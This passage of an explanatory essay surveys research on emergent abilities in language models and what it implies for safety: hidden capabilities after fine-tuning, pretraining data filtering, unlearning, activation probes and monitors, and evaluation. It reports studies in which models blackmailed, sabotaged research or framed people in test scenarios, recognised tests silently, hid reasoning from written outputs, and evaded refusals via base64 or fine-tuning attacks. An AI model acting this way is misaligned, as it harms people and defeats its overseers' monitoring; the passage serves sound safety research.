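| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.2475 |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | Common task, feature 9 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | Rare task | 0.0100 |
| 11 | Common task, feature 10 | 0.0099 |

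The smallest network that learns the rare task has width 10. A network of width 9 has plenty of room for the task, which needs only one feature, but uses that room for a minor detail of the common task. More data in the same proportions won't help, but if the rare task made up 4% of the data, a width of 5 would be enough.

During training, this competition turns into a cycle of learning and forgetting. A batch with rare examples pushes a small network towards the rare task, and then the common tasks, which it hasn't fully learned, push it back. A larger network has nearly finished learning the common tasks, so they push it back much less. The team checked this by withholding the rare task and then supplying it in bursts, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks forgot the task between bursts, while larger ones built on what they had learned.

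They then trained OLMo, an open family of language models, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two tasks to the ordinary training text that were unlikely to appear anywhere else. Both tasks used 100 random words, each assigned a secret number. In one, the model had to judge whether the first of two words had the lower number. In the other, it had to add the two words' numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 100. The frequency of the task examples ranged from about a thousand in every batch to one every ten batches.

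The larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples and could handle word pairs that weren't in the training examples. Longer gaps between examples made learning worse even when the overall frequency stayed the same. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to overlap with the direction needed for the comparison task, but in the 1-billion-parameter model the average overlap was almost zero.

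This fairly strongly supports the part of the theory about frequency. The OLMo tests did not vary complexity systematically, and their largest model is much smaller than the one that could add three-digit numbers. But a similar pattern has appeared in other work. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Gu and co-authors mixed invented biographies into web text and found two sharp transitions in how well models learned the facts, one that depended on model size and another that depended on the share of biographies.

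However, a rare task that appears at width 10 is not emergent under the 2025 definition, because it appears alone, with no shared regularity behind it. According to both papers, the data determine much of what a model learns, but the papers explain different events.

### Can later training add what pretraining missed?

Huang and colleagues assume that post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, can still teach a small model tasks it failed to learn. To reflect this, they chose tasks that every network in their study could represent. The assumption seems to conflict with the wrapper claim, because if the small model never learned the task, it has no existing ability for a wrapper to modify.

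The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Jain and colleagues claim that fine-tuning rarely alters existing capabilities, which leaves room for it to add new ones. Their control model eventually learned to write plot twists, though more slowly than the models that had once had the ability. How quickly a model learns may therefore be the best way to tell whether it is reusing an old ability or learning a new one.

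The utility ranking suggests why fine-tuning can succeed where pretraining failed. A dataset devoted to the rare task raises its frequency from 0.01 to nearly 1, and the competition disappears. The ranking also implies that a network of width 9 would lose the task again if it were trained on the original mixture again. The new ability would be the fragile one, as we would expect from the wrapper claim.

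Some indirect evidence supports the premise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite work by Snell and others in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability emerge at smaller scales. They take this to suggest that smaller models may have the capacity for the task but too few examples of it in their pretraining data. The same result could mean that the small models already had a latent version of the ability. Comparing them with models whose pretraining data contained no examples of the task would help distinguish these explanations.

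### Metrics and random seeds

The best-known objection to emergence came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored them. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts only if all ten are right. If accuracy on each word rises smoothly from 70% to 95%, the share of perfect answers jumps from 3% to 60%, so steady improvement looks abrupt.

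The choice of metric explains many reported cases of emergence, but not all. Zhao and colleagues report that, by Schaeffer and co-authors' own count, only 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps remained emergent. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two sets of multiple-choice questions, even the probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, turned sharply upward once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported transitions and not others.

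Lubana and colleagues found that the loss itself, which is continuous, dropped suddenly when their network learned a regularity. They also argue that a smooth metric can be a bad one. If the right answer to a sum is 21, a score based on the average error per digit treats 22 and 11 as equally wrong, although 22 is much closer. Their own results give the objection a little support, because on the lenient word-by-word score for unscrambling, the jump that came with the type constraints was so small that it showed only when they zoomed in.

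Random variation is a more serious problem for explanations based on data. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks on the same kinds of data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

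They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways and training each version further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to answer in the right format and others scored near zero. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure. However, resetting the top of one pretrained model is a low-compute substitute for 80 separate pretraining runs, and the ability tested was largely one of format.

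In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, using ten different random seeds for each size. Simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, appeared abruptly at different points in different runs, and never appeared in some small models. Larger models usually acquired them earlier. The jumps coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on through its attention mechanism.

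The team then copied attention patterns from the first saved model that could do a task into the one saved just before it. With patterns from up to 16 attention heads, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. The earlier model could evidently already do the rest of the task, much like the circle-drawing network with its hidden ability. But the copied patterns may contain much of the solution, as the transplants in Xun's experiment may have.

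Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each of which is another chance to find the right pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to less interference between tasks. Their OLMo models gained both heads and width as they grew, so the test scores alone can't fully separate the two explanations, which could easily both be true.

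The seed results show that training data alone do not determine when an ability appears, though data may still affect how likely a run is to acquire it. In Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, most runs failed to learn the format when 5% of the data were questions, but all 80 runs learned it when the share was above 20%. Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over only three seeds, too few to show whether their networks would also split into groups. Anyone forecasting an ability from the data would probably have to give a probability rather than a specific point in training.

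### A loose use of the word

Krakauer and colleagues object to the use of the word "emergence". They argue that in the study of complex systems, it means that a system has reorganised so that its behaviour can be predicted from a simpler description that leaves out the details. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and density without following individual molecules. By this definition, a sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program that works only once someone has added its last loop will improve abruptly, but nobody would call that emergent.

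They also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, where simple parts produce complex order by themselves, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models are knowledge-in systems. If training has simply copied the structure of the data into the network piece by piece, the result is learning, and describing it with concepts borrowed from physics adds little.

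The 2025 definition partly meets this, because it requires a regularity and several affected tasks as well as a jump. But because the jump is still required, a network that gradually formed a compact internal grammar would count as emergent for Krakauer and colleagues and not for Lubana and colleagues. The order parameters in the experiment also measure outputs, whereas Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network.

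Some such evidence exists, since the network's attention heads came to reflect sentence structure during the same short period in which the network learned the grammar. For the ten classes, where the percolation theory applies, the evidence is mainly the network's output and the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A more direct test would be to find where the network represents an entity's class, change that representation, and see whether the properties the network allows for that entity also change.

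## What the view implies for making AI systems safe

Developers usually judge safety training by behaviour. They send the model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Lubana's work gives reasons to doubt how much a good score proves, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning usually hides an ability without deleting it. Lubana and co-authors state this for fine-tuning at fairly low learning rates.
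2. Ordinary prompts can miss an ability that a model has. They state this too, and demonstrated it in image generators.
3. A model can gain an ability abruptly during training. They state this as well. It follows, though this step is an inference, that a test of one version soon goes out of date.
4. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous ability is absent. This is an inference from the other steps.

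The Future of Life Institute's biography lists the three underlying problems but doesn't draw the conclusion. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. This survey of 18 open problems, which credits Lubana as a major contributor, notes that safety-tuned models "retain undesirable capabilities and knowledge" and that developers can only train against an ability they know about. GPT-4, for example, could read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and people used this to get around its refusals.

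How weak the evidence is depends on how often a model that has the ability would pass the test anyway. Let p be the evaluator's initial estimate that the model has the ability, and q the chance that such a model passes. If a model without the ability always passes, then after a pass the estimate becomes

qp / (qp + 1 − p).

As an invented example, if p starts at 50% and 95% of capable models pass after safety training, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 49%. A tougher test that only 20% of them passed would lower it to 17%.

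The conclusion is about whether the ability exists, not how the model will behave. If a company runs a model on its own servers and users can't retrain it, reliable refusals may be enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and a hidden ability matters much more. Jain and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by calling for methods that change a model's abilities more substantially than fine-tuning does, especially methods that delete unsafe abilities.

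### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The surest way to keep a model from hiding an ability is never to teach it the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) start from the wrapper claim, which they quote on the first page. Robert Kirk, who co-led the 2023 paper, also worked on this one. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, after filtering out biology texts related to weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, while a looser one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

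The team measured the result with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first removed many of the questions, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The models were still substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

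This is probably the best large-scale support for the wrapper claim. It makes the same kind of comparison as the TinyStories experiment, with models about 76 times larger. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Teaching the knowledge from scratch takes more training than reviving it, but a determined attacker might still have the resources to do it.

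Filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a prompt.

Someone also has to decide what is dangerous before the data can be filtered. Anwar and colleagues warned that harm often depends on context, and that simple filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. Two findings on emergence suggest that filtering might get harder as models grow. In the percolation experiment, a network inferred facts that were not in its data. In the OLMo tests, larger models learned from rarer examples, so a few missed documents could matter more. Neither study tested filtering, so this is speculative.

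A more recent idea is to keep the knowledge but store it separately. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of a method that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses, to particular modules of a language model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so it could give trusted biologists a more knowledgeable version. A developer who published the weights would presumably have to delete the modules, since anyone could switch them back on.

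### Editing a finished model

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so developers would like to remove a dangerous ability from their existing model. Most editing methods assume that the ability is located in a few parts of the network that researchers can find. Anwar and colleagues doubt that the tools for finding those parts are reliable enough. They also point out that research on unlearning has mostly removed specific facts rather than broad abilities.

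Even changing one fact in a model can damage its other knowledge. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), with Lubana as last author, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained a transformer on an invented web of related facts. Editing facts about one entity also distorted the model's representations of others, which harmed its recall and its ability to infer new facts. The team found similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. Methods designed to remove a whole skill may fail differently, however.

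Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering could not do, and the two methods worked better together than either alone. But ordinary fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, so the method looks more like another wrapper around the model's harmful capabilities than a deletion of them.

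O'Brien and colleagues also tried to overwrite the knowledge by mixing false biology into the last stage of training, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false texts increased the models' attention to biology in general and made the answers easier to guess.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that compressing a model might help remove abilities that nobody knows about. They describe GPT-4 Turbo as a compressed version of GPT-4 and report that it was considerably worse at reading ciphers. But this is one comparison between two commercial models, and a developer who used compression this way would have little control over which other abilities it removed.

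### Reading the model's activations

If a dangerous ability can't be removed, a developer can at least watch for its use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, including Lubana, tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise exchanges that could lead to serious harm, and the probes also worked on real conversations. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the main model had already computed the activations. The researchers suggest using probes as a first filter and sending suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more computation.

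Xun's finding that a network may hold information without using it matters less for monitoring, because a monitor only has to read the information. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) supports this distinction, suggesting that a direction that works well for monitoring may be useless for controlling a model. From the 1,000th training step onwards, probes on models of every size tested scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Steering the models along the same directions had no effect in 43 of 48 conditions and did significant harm in four.

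A probe also finds only what someone has trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help by breaking activations down into concepts without a list of what to look for. But *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, shows that each type of autoencoder has built-in assumptions about how a network stores concepts, and can miss concepts that don't fit them. Some concepts need several dimensions, for example, and some can't be separated from others by a straight boundary. So if an autoencoder finds no dangerous concept, that is only weak evidence that the network has none, much as a polite refusal is only weak evidence that a model can't do what was asked.

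Even so, monitoring models' internals is becoming more urgent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more.

Models may also recognise tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. With this method, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. If a model behaves well partly because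 it recognises a test, the test result predicts its behaviour elsewhere even less reliably.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training as well as afterwards, so that developers can influence what a model learns. This is the company's programme, and not necessarily Lubana's own position. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it. The danger of using probes in training is that a model may learn to score well on a probe without having the property the probe is meant to measure. Developers could then no longer rely on that probe for monitoring. Keeping some probes out of training would help them detect this.

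### Testing with more than prompts

Better prompting can raise a model's score substantially. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% with special prompts and a tool for running code. Nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one, so a low score sets only a lower limit on the model's ability.

Evaluators can also supply worked examples, search automatically for effective prompts, alter activations or fine-tune the model, all of which O'Brien and colleagues did. Stronger methods can also overstate an ability. The team's attacks on activations worked on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge each answer separately, perhaps because they brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

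Fine-tuning is the hardest method to interpret, because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. The best check is a control model that never had the ability, as in the TinyStories experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained control models with 6.9 billion parameters, but hardly anyone would pretrain a second frontier model for this purpose. An easier substitute might be to invent a task of similar difficulty that the model can't have seen, and compare how quickly it learns that task and the original one. Matching the difficulty would be hard, but a very large difference in learning speed would still be informative.

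According to the Future of Life Institute's biography, Lubana's interests at Harvard included better evaluations of open-ended models and methods for forecasting agentic capabilities, which let a model carry out tasks on its own. Forecasting is less developed than evaluation, since the percolation theory can't yet predict when a transition will happen and random seeds add uncertainty. For now, forecasts are probably more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding that it doesn't need testing.

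### Better safety training might generalise

The main counter-argument is that safety training has often been poor, and that better training could improve behavior even in situations it never covered. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

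The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts with more explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

They also trained the model to advise *users* facing ethical dilemmas. This matched their best result from the lookalike scenarios with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

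Other work supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original misconduct fits the wrapper claim rather well. They think Claude's safety training covered conversations but not tasks involving tools, so in those tasks the model fell back on habits from pretraining, some of them learned from science fiction. In one scenario, misconduct was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training the base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. This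 training is closer to extra pretraining than to ordinary safety fine-tuning, so the result also gives some support to acting early.

Some of Anthropic's own researchers are not confident that such training carries over to new situations. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

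Neither the successes nor Lindsey's remark shows whether training removed a capability. The blackmail tests measure what a model chooses to do, and Claude can presumably still write a threatening email. The missing test is to fine-tune the model towards the bad behaviour and see how quickly it returns. If the training generalised well, a hosted model would be much safer, and this test might not matter much for it. The test would matter for a model with published weights.

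### From small models to frontier models

Most of Lubana's evidence comes from networks far smaller than the frontier models that worry regulators. Frontier models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. That much training may change a network far more than the gentle fine-tuning that the wrapper claim covers, and it could create new abilities as well as alter old ones.

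Lubana and co-authors accept part of this objection, since they offer their small-model results as hypotheses. Anwar and colleagues say nobody fully understands why language models resist forgetting, and it is unclear how far explanations from image models and small or medium-sized language models apply to large ones. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning added new abilities to a base model, which is a deeper change than a wrapper.

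The hypotheses have held up fairly well so far, both in Lubana and co-authors' tests on Llama and OLMo models and in the filtering experiment, run mostly by other researchers. But none of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and none of the checks involved the kind of reinforcement learning now used to train frontier models.

Kutasov and colleagues offer a little evidence on that point. They trained some Haiku-class models, the smaller kind in the Claude family, on constitution documents, then put all the models through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefits of the documents persisted. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase the effects of earlier training, but here it pushed in the same direction as the documents, which made those effects more likely to last.

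The objection applies to some of the three premises more than others. The problem with prompting doesn't depend on small models, since GPT-4's mathematics score showed it clearly. Sudden gains may become harder to predict if reinforcement learning adds abilities of its own. The objection applies most to the wrapper claim, which depends on how much training changes the network. A developer could test that claim by using reverse fine-tuning to try to recover an ability that a frontier model showed before reinforcement learning but no longer shows.
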